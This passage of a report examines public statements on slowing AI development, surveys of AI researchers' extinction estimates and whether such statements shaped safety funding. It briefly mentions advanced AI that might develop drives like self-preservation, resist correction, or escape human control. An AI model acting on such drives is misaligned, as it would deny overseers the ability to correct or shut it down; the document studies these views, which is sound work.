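The organisers let signatories add personal comments, and 76 had done so when the list had 1,171 names. These comments and other statements show that people who signed the same text held different views on slowing or stopping AI development. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, wrote elsewhere that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having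 no plan for one would be negligent. Another OpenAI signatory, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause.

Nate Soares of MIRI, who had signed the pause letter, was one of the statement's sharpest critics and thought it too weak. He argued that "address emerging risks" would make the public think of today's security failures, while many signatories meant AI replacing humanity. He wanted them to ask for the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". In reply, thezvi agreed that this wording was better but thought the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatories. He regarded the ambiguity as deliberate and right. The ambiguity may well have been good politics, but it makes the statement poor evidence of how large a danger its supporters expect.

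#### The three texts side by side

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | FLI | FLI | Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI |
| Who could sign | Anyone | Anyone | Employees of frontier AI companies |
| Demand | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Prohibit superintelligence | Build the tools for a slowdown |
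| Who must act | AI companies, or governments if they refuse | Not specified | The US government, with other countries |
| When it ends | After six months or more | When scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Not applicable |
| Evidence cited | Research, company reports and interviews in footnotes | None | None |
| Room for reservations | None beside the name | Selected comments in FLI's press release | Optional personal comments |

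### Objections to a slowdown

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) answered the pause letter within days of its release in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks, but accused FLI of spreading fear and hype about imaginary "powerful digital minds". They wanted rules that would force companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models. They also charged that the letter addressed none of the harm AI was already doing. That charge is unfair about synthetic media, for which FLI had proposed watermarks, but fair about the badly paid workers who filter AI outputs and the artists whose work companies had taken.

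In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan observed that stopping new development does nothing about models already in use. FLI answered, as CAIS later would, that people can work on present and future harms at once. That is true, but someone worried mainly about existing products would get more from the letter's requests for audits and liability than from its main demand, a pause.

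Gebru and her co-authors also wanted migrants, artists and gig workers to have a say, rather than have academics decide for them. FLI's second condition in 2025, public support, partly meets this demand. The 2026 statement does not meet it at all, since only company employees could sign it.

Other critics doubted that a pause could work. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, told Reuters that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. FLI proposed that a pause cover any training run that used more than a certain total amount of computation. Kapoor and Narayanan thought this was the wrong focus. They argued that new abilities and risks now came mainly from connecting models to other software, and that a compressed model about as good as GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 laptop. Nobody could recall such models once they had spread. However, FLI wanted to delay the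 next generation of models, and a limit on large training runs could have done that even while people kept using the old ones.

Andrew Ng called the moratorium "a terrible idea" because AI was already helping people in education, healthcare and food, Fortune (2023) reported. He thought only governments could enforce it, and that having them halt technologies they don't understand would set a terrible precedent. He and LeCun made their case in an online discussion that drew thousands of viewers, according to VentureBeat. FLI had already accepted that governments might have to step in, so the disagreement was about whether governments could be trusted to do it well.

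By 2026 many people inside the companies had come to believe that governments were needed, because the companies faced what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down rather than race, but it gains by going faster whatever its rivals do, so all of them race. A company's promise to slow down doesn't solve this unless the others can check that it is keeping the promise, so the tools that the employees asked for would have to include a way to check.

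The same reasoning applies to countries, and the most common objection to slowing down in the United States is that China would catch up. FLI argued in 2023 that six months was too short for that. That argument is much weaker for an indefinite ban, and it fails if the gap between the leaders is smaller than six months. The 2026 signatories instead asked for an international effort from the start. Ball thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. China did not look close to agreeing, and by mid-September it was describing American calls to pace AI as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

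Money is also an obstacle. Axios put the share of the US stock market tied to expectations about AI at roughly 40 per cent, so a credible slowdown could make a lot of people poorer. Companies that are ahead might still gain from one, particularly if they help to write the rules. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that several experts thought both companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. That possibility is a good reason to have somebody else design the checks, but it doesn't explain why so many employees would sign a request that could reduce the value of their own shares.

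### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that Coxon had spent about three years in AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed that the company's staff believed AI could kill all humans, and put the probability at more than 10 per cent within ten years. Another Anthropic researcher wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried.

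Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that recent progress had changed his assessment. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). A senior Pentagon official rejected Coxon's warning as a "doom loop".

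None of the three joint texts includes a probability or a date for catastrophe. If *Pacing the Frontier* had included "more than 10 per cent within a decade", it would have lost the signatures of everyone who thought the figure was 2 per cent, and perhaps of some who thought it was 50. Hubinger had no co-signatories to lose. His number can also turn out to be badly wrong, which makes it more informative than a statement compatible with almost any future. Christiano could report that he had changed his mind, whereas a signature records only that a person agreed on the day they signed.

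An individual can also show sincerity by giving something up. Coxon told a reporter that he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from exaggerating the power of its products. His departure is better evidence against a marketing motive than any chief executive's signature. It doesn't make him right about the risk, and he had worked there for only about four months.

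Amodei's case shows the difference between the two kinds of text most directly. In July he signed a request for the option to slow down. In September, writing alone in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must actually slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Some of his fellow signatories had explicitly declined to call for a slowdown. Other major developers backed Amodei, while policymakers' reactions were mixed, according to White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

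Individuals can't establish how many others agree with them. Coxon and Hubinger both made claims about what their colleagues believed, and people who agreed with them had more reason to say so publicly than colleagues who thought they were exaggerating. Even if every employee at Anthropic considered extinction possible, most could put its probability at 1 per cent rather than 10. An anonymous survey would show what the staff believe far better than more posts from the most worried employees.

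## What surveys show about agreement among researchers

Surveys come closer than lists of signatures to measuring what share of a field agrees with a statement. A list can't show that share because nobody counts the people who declined to sign or never saw the statement.

People who run surveys ask everyone on a list the same questions and record disagreement as well as agreement. They know how many people did not reply, but not what those people think. Their choice of list and wording can still distort the results, and most arguments about surveys of AI researchers are about these choices.

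### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley whose lead researcher is Katja Grace. In 2016 and 2022 it surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) reports that the group contacted about 4,271 people that year and received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17 per cent. In October 2023 AI Impacts extended the survey to four more publication venues, reached 18,459 working email addresses and offered each person $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses, or 15 per cent.

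AI Impacts asked about extinction in two ways. In one, it told respondents to assume that there would one day be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It then asked them to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The second question, which did not include that assumption, asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Some respondents saw a version that replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023, a third group saw the original wording with a 100-year limit.

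| Outcome | 2022: answers, median, mean | 2023: answers, median, mean | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect | 559; 5%; 14% | 2,704; 5%; 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149; 5%; 15.7% | 1,321; 5%; 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 162; 10%; 20.5% | 661; 10%; 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | Not asked | 655; 5%; 14.4% | 41% |

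The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was also 5 per cent in 2016. Respondents disagreed widely, so the median doesn't represent a shared belief among AI researchers that the chance of extinction is 5 per cent. In 2022 a quarter of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes no chance, while nearly half gave them at least 10 per cent. In 2023 one in ten gave them at least 25 per cent. The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Respondents to the direct question may also have been thinking of a future in which people survive but permanently lose power, so their answers don't isolate extinction.

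In the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad. The median probability was 10 per cent for extremely good outcomes and 5 per cent for extremely bad ones.

The third row of the table looks like a mistake because the median for extinction through loss of control of AI is twice the median for extinction from AI generally, even though the second outcome includes the first and so must be at least as probable. With about 150 people in each group in 2022, the gap could have been chance, but it persisted in 2023 with much larger groups. Naming a cause probably makes an outcome easier to imagine. The effect is smaller than the medians suggest, because people like round numbers and the median moves from 5 to 10 once half of them answer 10 or more. The share who did so was 51 per cent when the question mentioned loss of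 control and 47 per cent when it didn't.

Wording mattered far more when AI Impacts asked about dates. The combined forecast in 2023 was a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. The date was 2116 when the question asked about every *occupation*, although the two questions ought to mean nearly the same thing.

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but its results do not seem to have appeared. AlexChalk (2025) asked other forum users for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts still listed them as "coming soon" in June 2026.

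### Objections to the questions and the sample

Tom Dietterich, the former AAAI president, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to answer them. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required people to assume the existence of a machine that not every researcher expects to be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

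Dietterich is right that one question told respondents to assume very capable AI, but this doesn't seem to have inflated the results. That question produced the lowest share of people giving 10 per cent or more. The direct questions, where a sceptic could answer that such AI would never exist, produced higher shares.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace adds that half the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. She also responds to an experiment in which Karger and colleagues gave people examples of very unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Participants' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. Grace answers that somebody who meant one in a million would have typed 0 or 1, not 5. This is a persuasive argument that respondents wrote down what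 they thought, but they may not have held those views firmly if a few examples can change an estimate so much.

The other large problem is that 85 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not reply. About 1,030 respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance. The share of all those contacted who would have done so could be anywhere from about 6 per cent, if every non-respondent would have given a lower figure, to 91 per cent, if none would have. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the response rate alone can't narrow the range, so the result depends on whether worried researchers were more likely to reply.

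Grace has good evidence that this did not determine the median. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so hardly anybody quit over the questions about extinction. Only 10.3 per cent said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had given these effects little or very little thought also gave a median of 5 per cent.

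This last result also supports Dietterich's doubt that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", since people who had barely thought about the subject can't have been doing so. Grace's best evidence that campaigners did not produce the 5 per cent figure is therefore also evidence that many of the people behind it were guessing. She accepts that the numbers are rough but argues that they disprove the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried, and the surveys do seem strong enough to disprove it.

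Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out a real gap that remains in the survey, which is that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply because they get less email. That concern matters less because Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes. They reported this in the peer-reviewed version, published under the same title in October 2025.

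Critics also noted that some of AI Impacts' money came from Open Philanthropy and other funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace replied that much of the money raised for the survey went to paying respondents, to reduce bias in who answered.

### An open question about worries

In June and July 2024, researchers at University College London (UCL) asked a question that did not suggest any particular danger: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report the results in *What are AI researchers worried about?* They invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers on a preprint server and analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3 per cent of invitations. Their stated response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey. Their population was broader than AI Impacts', since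 it included social scientists who study AI and scientists who apply it in other fields.

The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). About 126 people (3.4 per cent) mentioned existential risk.

Karanam, who did most of the sorting, cautions in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group, another 4.0 per cent, worried about aligning or controlling AI. Adding the answers about advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment brings the total to at most 12 per cent, since the team could put one answer into up to three categories. Karanam also found that people who wrote about misuse rarely explained what they had in mind. Some may have meant engineered pandemics, which could threaten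 human survival. Even so, long-term risk was clearly the main worry of only a small minority.

This is consistent with the AI Impacts median. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and are all certain that AI will spread misinformation widely online. All of them might name misinformation as their main worry. None would then choose extinction in answer to the UCL question, but their median answer to the AI Impacts question would still be 5 per cent.

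Results were similar in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where 86 per cent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh of 11 scenarios for extreme concern. The overall mood was also similar in the two surveys, with 87 per cent of UCL's respondents thinking that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

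Each team has criticised the other's survey. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities reveals little about their uncertainty. The first complaint is reasonable, but the second is rather unfair, because AI Impacts published the full spread of answers and emphasised how wide it was. Grace objects to UCL's low response rate, the lack of reported checks on who had not replied, and the exclusion of a fifth of completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues kept only the surveys whose respondents had clicked "yes" on the consent form, which may explain the exclusions.

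O'Donovan and colleagues go further than their data when they conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. Asking researchers about their greatest worry can't establish that, and 51 per cent of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, though the survey didn't define the term.

### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a much smaller survey meant to explain the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of those invited were NeurIPS authors, but he also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 of his LinkedIn connections and members of an AI safety fellowship he took part in. Because the sample was small and chosen partly for convenience, its percentages are a poor guide to what researchers in general think.

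Field found two clusters of respondents. Some saw future AI as a tool that people could always switch off, and tended to think that others exaggerated catastrophic risks. Others expected advanced AI to develop its own drives, such as self-preservation. Overall, 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, but the level of concern a survey finds can depend greatly on which statement it uses.

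Field also asked respondents how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the usual name for Conitzer and Russell's point that almost any objective gives an AI reason to preserve itself. In his results table, 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and he reports in the text that 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. In the abstract, he misreports the 21 per cent as the share who had *heard* of it.

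People who knew the idea better were less likely to think they could always switch off a misbehaving AI (a correlation of −0.30) and less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (−0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. Unfamiliarity could explain only a little of the scepticism, because squaring the correlations shows that familiarity accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in the first belief and 5 per cent in the second. Worry may also lead people to read about AI safety. The safety researchers in the sample, who mostly came from the fellowship, would produce the same pattern because they are both informed and worried.

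The same survey included a better test of Field's explanation. Field gave each respondent one of four short readings, three of them warnings about AI or other technologies and one an ordinary news article, and asked about their beliefs before and after. Respondents became slightly more concerned, but not by enough to rule out chance. One short passage is a weak treatment, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, so the result doesn't refute Field's explanation. But it doesn't support the hope that sceptics would change their minds if shown the argument.

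### Opinion on slowing down

In October 2023, seven months after FLI's pause letter, AI Impacts asked researchers what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose slower progress, including 5 per cent who chose "much slower", while 27 per cent chose the current speed and 38 per cent chose faster progress. The question did not mention a pause, but FLI had asked for a greater slowdown than most researchers wanted.

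Field's respondents were more cautious about AGI, which he defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Seven per cent thought nobody should ever build it, and 42 per cent wanted it eventually but not soon. The rest wanted it soon or as fast as possible, so his small sample was almost evenly split.

Three years later, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers' views could plausibly have changed this much after the events of 2026. But the original source of the figure has not been established, so the survey's sampling and wording cannot be judged, and the figure should not yet count as evidence of a majority.

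The figure could also arise without any change of opinion. If 35 per cent of researchers still want slower progress and they are twice as likely as their colleagues to answer a survey on the subject, they would make up 52 per cent of respondents. To rule this out, a reader would need to know whom the organisers invited, how many replied and whether the invitation mentioned risk. "Slowing or stopping" also combines people who want somewhat more caution with people who want development to end.

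### The statements compared with the surveys

Nobody has put the main statements themselves to a large sample of researchers, so the comparison has to rely on the closest questions available.

| Claim | Closest result | Support |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence explosion is unlikely (AAAI panel, 2009) | 49% in 2016 and 46% in 2022 thought the argument for one probably wrong | Slightly under half |
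| Safety research deserves more effort (research agendas, 2015 and 2025) | 49% in 2016, about 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 | Majority since 2022 |
| AI poses some risk of extinction (CAIS statement, 2023) | 58% in 2023 gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance | Majority, if disempowerment counts |
| That risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (CAIS statement, 2023) | None | Not measured |
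| AI companies should pause their largest training runs (FLI letter, 2023) | 35% in 2023 preferred slower progress | Minority for slowing; the pause itself not measured |
| Governments should prohibit superintelligence for now (FLI statement, 2025) | None | Not measured |
| The US government should support tools for a slowdown (company employees, 2026) | None | Not measured |

The first row comes closest to testing the AAAI panel's "overall" scepticism. AI Impacts described an argument that AI would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, once AI did nearly all research, and asked respondents how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. In 2022, 46 per cent put the chance at 40 per cent or less, 33 per cent put it above 60 per cent, and the rest said it was about even. Scepticism was the most common opinion, but fewer than half of respondents held it,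 so it could not be called the overall view.

The second row shows the clearest change. In 2016, slightly less than half of the respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority. FLI's letter on research priorities had therefore attracted thousands of signatures the year before without the support of a clear majority, though only 167 people answered that question.

Agreement with the CAIS statement is the hardest to assess, because researchers can accept its claim about risk without accepting its claim about priority. In a 2022 survey, AI Impacts presented researchers with Stuart Russell's argument about badly chosen objectives. Of those who responded, 58 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 27 per cent thought it more valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI.

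The comparison with nuclear war may have had even less support. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues of researchers who work on language, in which only 36 per cent agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. However, only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part, and people who put the chance at 5 per cent may differ on whether that counts as plausible.

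All the results in the table come from before the end of 2023, and opinion can change quickly. In the 14 months between the last two AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier. AAAI's survey of 475 people is more recent, but its question about halting AGI research doesn't match any of these claims.

The largest gap in the survey evidence is on remedies. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking experts in the United States and China which risks they see and which ways of addressing them are most promising. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority at first. Including experts in China could change the overall results, because AI Impacts found that researchers with a first degree from Asia expected very capable AI sooner, gave higher estimates of the probability of human extinction or disempowerment,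 and were less likely to reply.

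## Whether the statements shaped research or followed it

Surveys can show how many researchers agree with a statement, but researchers may agree with it and carry on exactly as before. They may also change direction for reasons that have nothing to do with it. Three questions help to tell whether the statements of 2009, 2015, 2017 and 2023 made a difference:

- Were researchers already studying the topic?
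- Did funders, authors or new institutions name the statement as a reason for what they did?
- Could something else explain the change, such as the success of deep learning, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* or the release of ChatGPT in November 2022?

The most persuasive evidence that a statement shaped research comes from a funder who cites it, unless the funder also wrote it. Conveners naturally think well of their own events. For example, in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016), staff credited its Puerto Rico conference with helping to launch "all of the great work" they did that year.

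### The 2009 call for verification research

The AAAI panel's call for better ways to verify the behaviour of complex systems is a good test case, because it was specific and researchers have had 17 years to act on it.

Some panel members were already working on this. Diana Spears, one of the 25 members, had published work on assuring the behaviour of adaptive agents in 2006, and a book on verifying neural networks came out the same year. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, FLI's 2015 agenda, cites both. It also cites the verified operating-system core seL4, which its developers presented in 2009 and must have started well before the panel reported.

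AAAI provided no money with the call. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had a programme on high-assurance software by 2012, but a military has its own reasons for wanting software that an enemy can't hijack. The clearest link between the panel and research money is a grant programme that FLI based on the 2015 agenda, in which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark quoted the panel's recommendation.

Two of the resulting projects, described in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, took opposite views of verification. One team planned to build simple agents that use formal proofs to decide whether a change to themselves is safe. The Swiss laboratory IDSIA argued that such proofs depend on unrealistic assumptions, and proposed letting a system make small, reversible changes and keep those that experience supports. Some of the money traceable to the panel's call therefore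 went to people who doubted the method.

The best-known advance, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), came from elsewhere. It is a method for proving facts about neural networks whose units output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Each unit has two cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. The method extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving systems of linear constraints, to handle these units, and splits them into cases only when it has to. Katz and colleagues tested it on a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and could handle networks about ten times larger than any that researchers had verified before. Earlier methods had been practical only for very small networks with a single hidden layer, according to *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

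Katz and his colleagues wanted to make neural networks usable in safety-critical systems that need formal guarantees. By 2017 the networks were good enough for engineers to consider putting them in aircraft. That explains the work better than a recommendation made eight years earlier does.

Verification has since become an established speciality. Its researchers hold a regular competition, which reached its fifth round in 2024, and are still trying to verify larger networks, as in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). The field's growth is hard to measure. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted papers on 11 safety topics but left verification out because they could not find search terms that returned mostly relevant results.

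The panel called for more research of a kind that one of its members already did and that aviation and the military wanted regardless. The panel may have encouraged some researchers, but the later work can be explained without it. Its more visible result is Stanford's AI100.

### FLI's 2015 grants

The January 2015 letter led to research funding much more directly. Within days of its release, Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Kumar (2015) writes in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that the widespread agreement among researchers moved Musk to donate, and quotes him as saying of them, "I agree with them, so I'm today committing $10M". FLI also named the letter as its reason for inviting proposals.

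All of this comes from FLI, which wrote the letter and ran the grants, though Musk's own words support it. The letter can't have caused his worry, because he had already said in 2014 that AI was probably the biggest existential threat. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) includes that remark in its timeline. The letter probably persuaded him that there were respectable researchers to fund.

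#### How FLI chose the projects

FLI planned to spend $6 million of Musk's money in the first round. According to Communications of the ACM, applicants had to submit a proposal of 300 to 1,000 words by 1 March 2015, and those selected had until 17 May to submit a full version. They could work on advanced future AI, or on present problems whose solutions might be first steps towards long-term ones. Nearly 300 applied, and a review panel made the final choices in late June.

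The foundation Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. It also explained in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that Musk's money had to be paid out evenly over three years, so FLI could hardly have spent it all if it had funded any shorter projects.

On 1 July FLI announced awards of about $7 million to 37 teams, roughly one applicant in eight. FLI now gives the total as $6.5 million, perhaps because some teams did not draw their full awards. The projects included:

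- three on AI systems that learn what people want by observing them;
- one at MIRI on simple models of AI that does not resist correction;
- one by Manuela Veloso on AI that explains its decisions, and one by Tom Dietterich on systems that notice when a situation is unfamiliar;
- a study of AI's economic effects, and a one-day summit in Washington on the future of work;
- a $136,000 study of how to keep weapons under human control, and a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre with $1.5 million earmarked for it, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*;
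- $49,310 for AI Impacts, as Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported.

The last of these grants supported the group that later ran the largest surveys of AI researchers' views on extinction. Veloso and Dietterich had both sat on the 2009 panel. Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi, who had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference, also won grants.

#### What would have happened anyway

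A grant changes research only if the recipient would otherwise have done something else. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) is the most useful evidence, because Open Philanthropy's staff tried to judge which projects would have happened anyway. They considered nine of the 37 projects promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme, and another four particularly likely to help the field grow. They thought at least some of the six policy projects would probably have gone ahead regardless, and that eight recipients from the effective altruism community would have been somewhat likely to pursue similar projects.

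Open Philanthropy's staff were less partial than FLI's but hardly outsiders. Daniel Dewey, whose opinions they report, had co-written the 2015 agenda and helped FLI run the grants before joining Open Philanthropy. FLI's staff also reviewed the text before publication. Dewey had low confidence in his judgments because nobody had studied the projects in depth.

The review also mentions a growing worry that researchers might describe work they were going to do anyway as safety research. It doesn't name anyone who did this, and a project description can't show whether someone did. One team wanted to improve software that writes programs from a user's examples by having it infer what the user meant. They presented this as a contribution to "valid behavior", much as the FLI agenda used the term "validity". They may have found a new use for their skills, or they may have relabeled work they already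 planned to do.

MIRI's case is circular. Its researchers cited FLI's priorities document as the reason for their project, but the document had already cited several of MIRI's technical reports, and part of the project was to "continue" existing work. The funding let them do more of that work but did not change its direction.

By FLI's count, the programme had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers after a year and a half, and grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Those are respectable numbers for $7 million, though taking part in a workshop is a minor achievement. Many of the projects received only about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost. FLI had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong teams from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected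 that this was partly why deep learning was under-represented. If so, the programme missed some of the people best placed to study the technology that soon came to dominate the field.

### Money from other funders

The letter's largest financial effect may have come through Open Philanthropy's later spending. In 2014 its staff began looking into the risks of AI and wanted to know what mainstream computer scientists thought of arguments like those in *Superintelligence*. They paused this work when they heard that FLI was planning a conference on the subject, and sent two people. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update", because the letter made it fairly clear that a wide variety of experts saw real risks worth researching. After working on the FLI grant, Open Philanthropy decided that the cause could justify a full-time hire and took Dewey on for a trial.

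Here an independent funder cited the letter as a reason for changing its mind. But Bostrom's book had helped raise the question, and the funder's staff already planned to ask experts about it. Without the letter, they would probably have reached a similar answer more slowly.

The evidence is weaker for the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Open Philanthropy understood that an NSF programme director had contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and that Russell then argued for including similar language in a call for proposals. NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015), issued that August, invites research to ensure that "intelligent systems behave as intended", including after people start using them. NSF did not mention FLI and attributed the notice to growing interest among researchers. It also said there was no new programme or separate budget, so proposals on these topics had to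 compete with all others. Open Philanthropy thought a DARPA programme on explainable AI might be connected too, but had no specific evidence.

Some of the influence probably came through personal contact. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda from June 2016, had six authors. Among them, Dario Amodei had helped select FLI's grants, Paul Christiano had received one, and Jacob Steinhardt had attended the Puerto Rico conference for Open Philanthropy. All three might have written the paper anyway, since people who care about a subject tend to go to its conferences. Open Philanthropy wondered whether the grant selection process had deepened Amodei's interest in safety, but was not confident that it had.

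### How much safety research there is

If the statements had redirected AI research on a large scale, the change should appear in publications. The most recent count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, was posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 onwards, based on their titles and abstracts. A paper counted as safety research if it mainly concerned advanced AI and the danger that such systems might not do what people want. Papers on fairness, or on the reliability of narrower systems, went into other categories.

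| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (two of the three conferences) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The conferences grew a great deal, but their growth explains little of the rise in safety papers. If safety papers had kept their 2019 share of all papers, there would have been about 41 in 2025 instead of 744.

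Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, got very similar results from a larger set of ten conferences, including three on AI ethics. Safety papers made up 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 and 6.4 per cent in 2025, when they overtook papers on ethics. The two counts are not fully independent, because both used DeepSeek models to sort papers. Silva also ran samples through another company's model, which agreed closely with DeepSeek's on which papers to examine further, but only moderately on which of those were about safety or ethics. Errors of that kind are too small to explain an increase from 34 papers to 1,282.

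A broader definition gives a much larger number of papers but a smaller share of AI research. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks research on new technologies, estimates that researchers published about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, and that the annual number grew by 312 per cent. These articles made up only about 2 per cent of AI research. The share is smaller than at the conferences in 2026 because ETO compares safety with all AI publications up to 2023, most of which do not appear at leading conferences.

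The number of full-time staff at safety organisations has also grown, from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. Its author guessed some of the figures, and a commenter objected that the total omits many academics who work on safety outside these organisations. The founding dates are more informative. Of the 70 entries for technical groups, five date from before 2015, eight from 2015 to 2019, 27 from 2020 to 2022 and 30 from 2023 to 2025. So the boom in new groups was well under way before ChatGPT's release or the CAIS statement.

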